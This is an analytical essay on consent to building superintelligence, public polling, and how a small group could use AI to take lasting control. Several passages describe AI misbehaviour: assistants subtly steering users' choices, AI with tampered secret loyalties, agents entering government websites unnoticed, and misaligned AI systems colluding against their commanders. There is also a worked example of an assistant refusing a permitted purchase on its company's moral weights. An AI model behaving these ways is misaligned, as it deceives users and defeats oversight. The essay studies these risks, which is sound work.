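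This is a good test for refusals, but it would miss subtler influence. An assistant could put lentils at the top of every list and describe them a little more warmly than beef. The man wouldn't notice, so he would have no reason to switch. This is power in Lazar's sense, though not coercion, and it could matter far more if the subject were an election.

On whether coercion would be unjustified, Steingrüber and Baum point out that reasonable people disagree about ethics, so a company can't defend its values just by saying they are correct. But they add that someone so unsure about ethics needs to explain how they know coercion is wrong. One answer is that people can be more certain about some moral claims than others.

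Experts might instead use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. It tells them to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness = Σ (probability that a moral theory is true × how good the theory says the option is)

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to buy him a steak. The company that built the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, which it scores at −100, and a 70% chance that it is a harmless pleasure, which it scores at +10. The expected score is −30 + 7 = −23, so the assistant should refuse if refusing scores 0. If the company lowers the chance that it is seriously wrong to 5%, the expected score is +4.5 and the assistant should buy the steak. Somebody has to choose these probabilities, and the man may reasonably ask why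 it should be the company.

Democratic methods have a similar difficulty, because people have to agree on voting rules before they can vote, and some may reject the rules. They may also agree on so little that experts have to decide the rest. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that the best approach may combine expert judgement and public input with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have similar values.

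Competition is a sensible answer for shopping assistants. It would not help with an AI that sets a national budget, because a citizen can't choose a different budget for herself. She also can't choose to live in a world without superintelligence once a company has built it.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how it should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more emphasis on being impartial and accessible. Participants split over whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public constitution left that question out, which is the problem Steingrüber and Baum describe.

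Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including disability. Neither was a commercial product, but in 2024 Anthropic added a disability-rights principle from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer document that its own staff wrote, with comments from outside experts.

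In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from its models, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI itself chose which differences to address and changed the document in those places.

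The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys. Its research director, Agnew, describes using the answers to build tests of how well language models predict the views of particular groups. Better predictions could help a company serve people it knows little about, but even perfect predictions would not give those people a vote on what the model does.

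These exercises have improved some models a little, and they show that ordinary people can write usable rules. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked participants whether to build a more capable system.

### What would count as consent

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres argues that AI companies talk about democracy but are building what they expect to be the most powerful technology in history without anyone's permission, which Torres calls a form of tyranny. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The New Yorker that the company was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but this never happened. Torres says Altman was lying, but dropping the plan doesn't prove that he was.

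Whether the companies have consent depends partly on what consent means. A patient who signs a form before an operation gives *actual* consent. People who accept a chatbot's terms of service give actual consent to those terms, but not to the company using their subscription fees to build a superintelligence. A farmer who has never used a chatbot hasn't given actual consent to either.

*Tacit* consent is consent that people show by what they do. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country, even just by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. The same reasoning would suggest that a billion people have approved of AI by using it. David Hume replied to this kind of argument that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he could leave only by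 jumping into the sea. An accountant who uses AI because her employer would otherwise sack her is in a similar position. Even a keen user has approved at most of the tool he uses.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Surgeons still rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they can't ask her. A company might likewise say that anyone who understood how many diseases a superintelligence could cure would want one, but the company can ask the public.

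One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that no company could get it from eight billion people, and that one person could veto a cure for cancer. Democracies have the same problem with every law, and they deal with it by holding votes in which everyone can take part and whose results a later vote can reverse. A company could seek permission from elected governments instead of each individual. That would be much better than asking no one, though a law passed in Washington would not give Kenyans a say.

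The other common reply to Torres is that nobody voted on the steam engine, the car or the internet either. That is true, and many people are glad there was no vote, because one in 1830 might have stopped the railways. But societies could see what those technologies did and then decide how to live with them. Cities that found cars dangerous introduced speed limits. People can't regulate a superintelligence afterwards if they have already lost the ability to override it.

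There are also precedents for asking the public. In 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. About 50.5% voted no, and the station never opened. The decision was expensive, and opponents of nuclear power may well have been wrong about the risk, but the voters were deciding about a danger they would have had to live with.

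Torres adds that AI companies' own warnings make their case unusual. If a fertiliser company in Toronto announced that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, it could not expect to carry on as normal. People can reasonably accept that inventors don't ask permission to sell them something useful, but it is much harder to accept that inventors need no permission to put everyone's life at risk.

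### What people say when someone asks them

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The statement lists loss of dignity and control among the dangers, and by requiring public support it treats consent as separate from safety. It doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure public support.

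More than 800 people had signed the statement when it came out on 22 October 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Steve Wozniak. The institute gives two totals. Its list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures, while the statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Many people object by either count, but the totals don't measure what share of the public they represent.

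Polls are better evidence of that. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey the firm carried out for the institute. The institute published another with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies AI regulation, published a third in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). All three polls were in the United States.

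| Poll | Sample | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How companies should develop AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 64% said never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable; 16% said through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
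| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Not building AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |

The questions in the 2026 polls make it easy to say yes, since few people would admit to wanting AI that nobody can control. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a plainer question in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

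Poll answers also depend on the options offered. Voters asked by the AI Policy Institute preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

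So Torres is probably wrong that the public would end AI development altogether if it could vote. The polls support the narrower claim that most Americans don't want companies to build superintelligence on present terms. But only 30% in the 2025 survey said that nobody should ever build it. Another 34% would accept it once they knew it was safe and controllable, a condition companies could try to meet.

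In the same survey, 65% also thought that concentrating power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. The share was 75% among people who knew most about what AI can already do and 48% among those who knew least. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, people favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations over technology companies, which came fourth. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

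Attitudes to being governed by AI are more divided. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers a survey of 1,496 likely American voters under 40. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey. Interviewers asked whether, if AI kept improving, people would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. 41% supported this and 49% opposed it (34% strongly). Interviewers first told people that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, which probably increased support. They didn't mention whether voters could take the power back.

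The Collective Intelligence Project asked a milder question in its Global Dialogues and reports that 36.6% of 1,103 people in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But as Estlund argued, thinking someone would decide well isn't the same as agreeing to be ruled by them. Agnew also found that 36.9% of people distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots, though the companies decide how the chatbots behave.

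Polls can't authorise anything, because people answer in a few seconds, often about something they have never considered, and can change their minds without consequence. But a company that claims tacit or hypothetical consent is making a claim about what people want, and these results are evidence against that claim.

### Does talk of superintelligence help the builders?

O'Sullivan thinks even warnings about superintelligence give the builders more power. If a technology could destroy humanity and only a few engineers understand it, those engineers seem indispensable. If it is also inevitable, asking whether to build it seems pointless. And if a less careful rival might build it first, slowing down seems irresponsible. A company can then present its speed as a safety measure. O'Sullivan calls the result feudal, because a small elite makes the decisions while everyone else is told that the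 subject is too technical for them and too urgent to wait.

He also thinks the companies' public-spirited rules fail when money is at stake. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left.

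The argument gives a reason builders might like to talk about superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they are right. A fire-door seller profits from warning people about fires, but their building may still be flammable. O'Sullivan notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI leads a quarter of the research at one of the companies building it.

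Critics can also use the builders' warnings against them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* takes the builders' predictions seriously and concludes that governments should stop the builders. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* used Anthropic's own warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power as a reason to condemn the company for racing to build it. It accuses Anthropic of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good" while weakening its safety pledges. Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the economist Oliver Hart signed it, as did some people who run other AI companies. The signatories range from people who want to halt superintelligence to people who want AI to advance faster, so they mainly share a distrust of Anthropic.

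O'Sullivan is more convincing about expertise. Citizens can decide whether the police should use facial recognition without knowing how engineers train a neural network, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. They can also decide how much risk to accept for a cure, or whether one company should control a technology that everyone depends on. Experts can tell them how likely an accident is, but as Dahl argued about guardians, no science determines how much risk is worth taking.

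Builders could answer that a rival won't wait for a citizens' assembly to finish its work. In an emergency, that might justify acting before consulting the public. It is a less convincing reason for never having consulted the public, because OpenAI has had ten years to do so since Altman described its plan for an elected board.

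## How a small group could gain lasting control

AI companies and the governments above them have always needed the public's cooperation, even though the companies have not needed its permission so far. Even a dictator can't collect taxes, run trains and guard the palace alone. If AI could do all of that, a few people might be able to rule everyone else permanently.

### What rulers need from other people

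In outline, the argument runs:

1. Rulers have needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, staff the government and fight.
2. Those people can refuse, so rulers have had to take some account of what they want.
3. AI could do nearly all of this work instead.
4. So rulers who controlled AI would lose their main reason to take account of anyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to states, drawing on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people largely because they relied on them for money, labour and military service. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, for example, and educated people may then demand a vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations.

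If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue by taxing its profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Saudi citizens pay no tax on their wages and don't elect a national parliament. But Norway also has a lot of oil, and it is still a democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found little sign that oil had made them less democratic. So a country with strong institutions could probably remain a democracy after losing its income tax.

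Replacing a government's human officials with AI might be dangerous because officials can refuse orders. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the two refusals helped turn the public and Congress against Nixon, who left office ten months later. An AI that followed every presidential order would have dismissed the prosecutor immediately, and nobody would have resigned in protest. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations.

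Soldiers matter most, because a government that has lost everyone else's support can still survive if its soldiers obey. In August 1991, hardline Communists sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones would carry out such an order unless somebody had designed them to refuse.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse together without being crushed. Slave owners needed their slaves' work, yet slaves had no political power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers non-profit, points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The rulers of those countries also need workers and soldiers.

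Being needed therefore doesn't guarantee people a vote, but it limits how badly a ruler can treat them. It also helps protect the votes they already have. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. The constitution requires her to go, but it takes people to enforce it. Officials stop carrying out her orders, and the police escort her out if necessary. If AI systems did those jobs and answered only to her, she might stay in power despite losing.

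### Why such control might last

Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, his generals turn on him, the economy collapses or another country invades. Francisco Franco tried to make his regime outlast him by choosing Juan Carlos as his successor. Franco died in November 1975, and Juan Carlos helped dismantle the dictatorship. Spain held free elections in June 1977.

Franco had to leave his regime to a person, who had plans of his own. An aligned AI could keep pursuing a dead ruler's goals without aging or losing interest. AI soldiers would have no reason to join a plot. If the regime also had far better weapons than everyone else, nobody outside could defeat it. Together, these changes would remove most of the ways people have escaped bad governments, though the regime could still fall if its founders gave the AI bad instructions or quarreled with one another.

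### Taking power on purpose

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three things that would help a small group that set out to gain lasting control. The first is AI openly loyal to a leader, such as a military system that obeys the president even when an order is illegal. The second is AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve an army or a ministry but actually serves whoever tampered with it. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anything available to the courts, the legislature or the press.

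Traditional coups need many people, and each of them might reveal the plan or back out. AI would reduce the number needed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expects the computing resources that train one very powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A leader with exclusive access to those copies would have a staff larger than most civil services, without recruiting anyone who might object.

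### Getting there without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual slide in which nobody has to seize power. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. An army automates because its rivals are automating, and a ministry does it to save money. Each decision may be sensible, and the AI may do exactly what each organisation asks. But together these decisions remove people from every position from which they could have refused to cooperate.

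Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI took most jobs, taxing AI companies to pay everyone a generous income would leave people dependent on the state. A nurse who works and pays taxes has some leverage over the government, because she can go on strike and it needs her money. If she lived on a state payment, she would lose that leverage. Her income would be safe only as long as the state was willing to keep paying it, and the state would have less reason to do so once it no longer relied on her work or taxes.

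In what they call *relative* disempowerment, people lose their influence but may live comfortably, much as in Bales's disenfranchisement. It could last a long time without anyone noticing much wrong, because crime might fall and public services improve. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food and energy because AI systems outbid them for land and electricity.

This process wouldn't necessarily leave a small group in charge. The owners of the AI might end up with most of the power. But if they couldn't keep up and let AI make their investments and write their strategies, they could lose that power, and nobody would be in control.

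*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a real weakness, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, at least at first, and a government facing 20 million angry former office workers might well restrict AI before it became too late. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that restricted AI could fall behind its rivals, and that companies would spend their growing profits on lobbying against restrictions. Both replies are plausible, but neither makes it inevitable that people would lose influence.

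Drift could also make a deliberate seizure of power much easier. Suppose a country automates its army and civil service over fifteen years, for ordinary reasons, under presidents who do not want to be dictators. The next president, who may be less scrupulous, would inherit a state that one person could run.

### Who has the chips and the models

AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, so their distribution gives a rough idea of who could do any of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how many chips each large company has and converts them to a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 (an AI chip).

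Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, so AI computing power is much more concentrated than wealth in general.

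Many leading developers rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of those they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can draw on their parent companies' supplies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, median estimate | 90% range |
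|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's five million is a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million, and the five were using around 30% of it. The rest ran things like advertising systems, smaller companies' models and other cloud customers' work. Epoch AI thinks the top developers' share could grow a lot within a few years.

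By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the five largest owners, all of which are American. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. More than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips may have reached China illegally in 2024, but it would take millions to close much of the gap. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" means companies based there, not the Chinese government.

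Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Other countries hardly train frontier models. Poleg's chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train them.

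The best models come from equally few companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Cotra (2026) wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another, so Anthropic's lead may be short.

These figures show how few organisations someone would need to control. If most of the chips are in the United States, an American president could try to command all the chips there through the law or by force, whereas Google could command only its own. The figures don't show that anyone is close to ruling the world. A company that owns chips can't necessarily use them as it likes, because it has promised many of them to customers.

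### Torges's 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives by the end of the century and that researchers solve alignment in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and no one can remove it. It would still count if it set the goals of the AI systems that ran everything and then retired. Torges leaves out gradual disempowerment because it doesn't involve anyone seizing power on purpose.

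Torges divides the danger into routes, such as an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and gives each a range of probabilities. The total is the sum of the midpoints. For the autocracy, the range is 2–10%, so it contributes:

(2% + 10%) / 2 = 6%

Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%. That leaves about 9% for the others:

6% (autocracy overtakes) + 8% (company leaders only) + 9% (all other routes) = 23%

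The most likely of the other routes is a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Another is a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states to share control. Torges thinks that less likely routes, such as a takeover by military officers, might bring the total to about 25%.

Adding the routes is reasonable, because only one group can end up in control. Using midpoints is more debatable. Someone who thinks the true value differs from 2% and 10% by the same factor would use the geometric mean, √(2 × 10), which is about 4.5%, instead of the midpoint, 6%. Using geometric means for every route would lower the total, and Torges accepts that the total could reasonably be a few points lower.

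The total depends even more on the chance that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to defeat or dominate everyone else. Torges puts this chance at 70%, and it affects nearly every route, because without that lead, someone who took over one country might never gain control beyond it. The total would fall to about 16% if the chance were 50% and rise to about 30% if it were 90%.

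To turn 23% into an overall forecast, one has to multiply it by the chances that its assumptions hold:

chance of this outcome = chance of superintelligence by 2100 × chance that alignment is solved in time, if so × 23%

The inputs below are purely illustrative. They are not Torges's estimates or anyone else's.

| Superintelligence by 2100 | Alignment solved in time | Fewer than 25 people in control |
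|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 3% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 95% | 80% | 17% |

Even these figures don't cover every way a few people could end up in charge. For example, a group might take control with AI that was less than superintelligent or only partly aligned. The risk also rises with the chance of solving alignment, because obedient machines are more useful to would-be rulers.

Torges set the ranges partly by gut feeling and partly with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. Ordinary coups at least have a historical record. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But nobody has ever used superintelligence to take over a country, so Torges had no comparable cases to draw on.

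The figure is still useful because it shows where someone who has thought carefully about the question expects the danger to come from. A reader who disagrees can change one number and see how the result changes. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 23% or, say, 12%.

### Presidents more often than engineers

Torges estimates that about 15 of the 23 percentage points of risk involve a head of government. He thinks companies are less likely to succeed because they would first have to overcome their own government, which can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. A chief executive would have to defeat or win over the army and the intelligence services, which a president who wants to stay in power already commands.

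Amodei, who runs an AI company, reaches a similar ranking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that are competitive in AI, then about other autocracies with large data centres, and then about companies like his own. He points out that AI companies control large data centres, train the most capable models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He warns that they could use that contact to brainwash their users, and says the public should scrutinise how they are run. But he thinks they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

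Amodei has an interest in putting his own industry last, but he may still be right, and Torges gives much the same reason. Amodei also warns about governments that may be his customers. Democracies have rules against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but he fears governments could get around these rules because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

Critics object that AI will divide humanity into a few who decide and everyone else. If Torges and Amodei are right, the few are more likely to be a president or party leader and that person's inner circle, perhaps including an engineer or two, than the San Francisco engineers critics often imagine. The objection still holds, because people who can't remove their rulers have lost their say, whether those rulers came from a laboratory or a parliament. An elected president starts with far more legitimacy than a chief executive,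 but loses it once people can't remove them.

It also makes one popular answer, a government takeover of technology companies, look less safe. A takeover would deal with the 8% from company leaders acting alone, but it would put the most capable AI and the army under the same person. Leaving AI to the companies also carries a risk, since a president could make a private deal with one of them.

### What stands in the way

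The strongest reason to doubt that a company could do this alone is that governments can tax, regulate, raid or nationalise it, but they have to be willing to. In September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" agreement at the White House. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Reuters reported in December that six companies had since agreed to hire outside auditors, which is an improvement, but that commitment is also voluntary. A government may also be reluctant to restrain a company that its army relies on.

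Rival companies are another check on a power grab. If OpenAI tried to seize power, Google and Anthropic would have models nearly as good and strong reasons to help stop it. But Cotra warns that this balance may not last through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader might then have weapons or hacking tools that its rivals couldn't counter.

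The companies are also less independent of one another than they look. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and SpaceX rents some to both Anthropic and Google. A supplier could cut off a customer that was planning a coup or resisting one. Competition between American companies does little to restrain an American president who has authority over all of them. Rivalry between countries could do more, unless their leaders make the sort of deal Torges describes.

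Employees could also refuse to help, much as the soldiers in Moscow did. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and got what they demanded, though their demand was to reinstate their chief executive. This check will weaken as AI takes over more of the companies' work, and it wouldn't help against a secret loyalty that only a few people knew about.

Finally, the builders might lose control themselves. Torges assumes that alignment works, but a real plotter couldn't be sure of it. To rule without soldiers and officials, he would have to give their jobs to AI, and no people would be left to help him if it disobeyed. Görgen notes that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI has confirmed, and that the company did not notice at first. That failure is a reason for a company to hesitate before putting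 its agents in control of an army.

Cotra describes how two governments could lose control of their AI systems at once. Every army would come to depend on AI for protection from other countries' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against the people who thought they were in command, even if the two systems had different goals.

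A sensible plotter would therefore wait until he could trust his AI completely. But ambitious people often overestimate how well they can control their allies. In January 1933, the German conservative Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor and boasted, "We've hired him." If a plotter made the same mistake with a superintelligence, he would lose power along with everyone else, and the public would be no better off.

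## Governance that keeps control both safe and shared

A would-be dictator will find it harder to seize power if many other people have AI as good as his. But the more people have it, the more likely it is that somebody causes a disaster, by accident or on purpose. If ten thousand companies had such a system, a terrorist who wanted it to design a virus could try the most careless of them, instead of having to get past the guards at the only laboratory that had one.

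Some invented numbers make the conflict clearer. Suppose each organisation with a superintelligence has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With n organisations:

chance of a catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

That is 1% for one organisation, about 5% for five and 63% for a hundred. But a single organisation might have a single leader. Suppose any leader in sole command has a 10% chance of trying to seize power. If a drastic use of the AI needed three of five leaders to agree, and each was equally tempted and decided independently, the chance would fall to about 0.9%. Real leaders wouldn't be so independent. For example, five generals who owed their careers to the same president might all do what she wanted.

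The second calculation shares control without creating any more AI systems, just as a bank can keep its gold in one vault and give two people a key each. Stopping an AI could also take fewer people than using it. For example, any one of the five could pause it, but restarting it would take four. This arrangement would be slow, and a keyholder might pause the AI to extort something from the others. People without a key would still have no say unless they could replace the keyholders. So any plan for governing superintelligence has to specify who holds the override and who can remove them.

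OpenAI argues in *Built for broad benefit* that a future with widely distributed power is safer, because more of the world can then help build defences. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman warned in September 2026 against both losing control of AI and concentrating it in a few hands. Wide distribution helps where defending is about as easy as attacking, as when thousands of programmers look for flaws in the same software. It helps much less against an engineered virus, which could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine.

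### What a fair arrangement needs

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to find requirements that people with different politics could accept. They ask how superintelligence should change the weight someone already gives to a goal, without arguing for one theory of justice. For example, if a person now gives equality a weight of X, the weight should become f(X), where the function f depends on the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. They call the result a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from many starting points.

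A socialist and a libertarian disagree about a guaranteed income, but both should find it easier to accept if it takes a much smaller share of the economy. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion, several times what the world produced in 2017. If the world economy grew about 75-fold, the same payment would take only 5% of it.

Several of their requirements bear on who should control AI:

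- **Universal benefit.** A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of building superintelligence, so she should also get some of the benefit.
- **Epsilon-magnanimity.** When a tiny fraction of total resources could give everyone a good life, it matters most that whoever has the resources isn't completely ungenerous. Giving 0.1% instead of nothing could matter more than giving 10% instead of 1%.
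- **Continuity.** The change should not concentrate wealth and power more than necessary, or reshuffle them more than necessary.
- **Conditional stabilisation.** If the world would otherwise destroy itself, someone must be able to prevent it, perhaps through intensive surveillance or a single top authority that nobody can challenge.
- **Speed.** Governments must be able to decide quickly, or else to slow AI down until they can keep up.

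Continuity and conditional stabilisation conflict in the same way as shared control and safety. An authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon would also be strong enough to stop anyone from voting it out. Making stabilisation conditional helps a little, because such an authority is then allowed only if the alternative is catastrophe. But the authority itself would probably judge whether that condition still held.

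Bostrom and colleagues also give self-interested people a reason to share power. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give control of one life on average, but if the value of power rises only with its square root, the certain option is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. A company head who doesn't know which company will win should therefore want guarantees for the losers. This reason weakens once one company is clearly ahead, so rivals need to agree on the guarantees before then.

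These requirements would not fully satisfy someone who objects to AI rule on grounds of dignity. A society could provide universal benefit and a great deal of magnanimity, keeping its people rich and safe, while leaving them unable to change anything. Bostrom and colleagues consider that political participation might seem "quaint and perverse" if people's interventions only made outcomes worse. They don't endorse this, but nothing on their list rules it out.

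They point out that consent could lose its value if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. A referendum that approved a handover of control might then reflect only the skill of whoever ran the campaign. They suggest that consent might count only if people had a capable AI adviser of their own. Voting could also fail if AI systems had votes and could copy themselves, because a million copies of one system would outvote a city. A society would then have to deny some minds an equal vote, limit copying or let people buy elections by paying for copies. Giving the public control of the override therefore requires deciding who counts as a member of the public.

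### Stopping before superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should prohibit AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would also have them cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a system, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Companies could still build AI with one or two of these traits, such as a highly intelligent drug-design system that couldn't act on its own. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls for a prohibition, with conditions for lifting it.

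The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that a race between companies or countries can end in only four ways: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy each other's ability to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects a side that is about to lose to attack before the winner can disempower it. He also expects sides that reach superintelligence together to lose control of their machines, which leaves stopping the race as the remaining option.

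The second step is less certain than he makes it sound. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union raced to build its own instead of attacking. But Soviet leaders could reasonably hope to catch up. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to make catching up impossible within weeks might take a bigger risk.

Under a halt, governments would hold the override, because they would decide what each data centre may run. Voters in a democracy could remove their government at the next election and lift the halt, which is a large advantage over every plan that ends in a superintelligence. But a halt wouldn't give anyone a new say, so people in a dictatorship would still have little influence.

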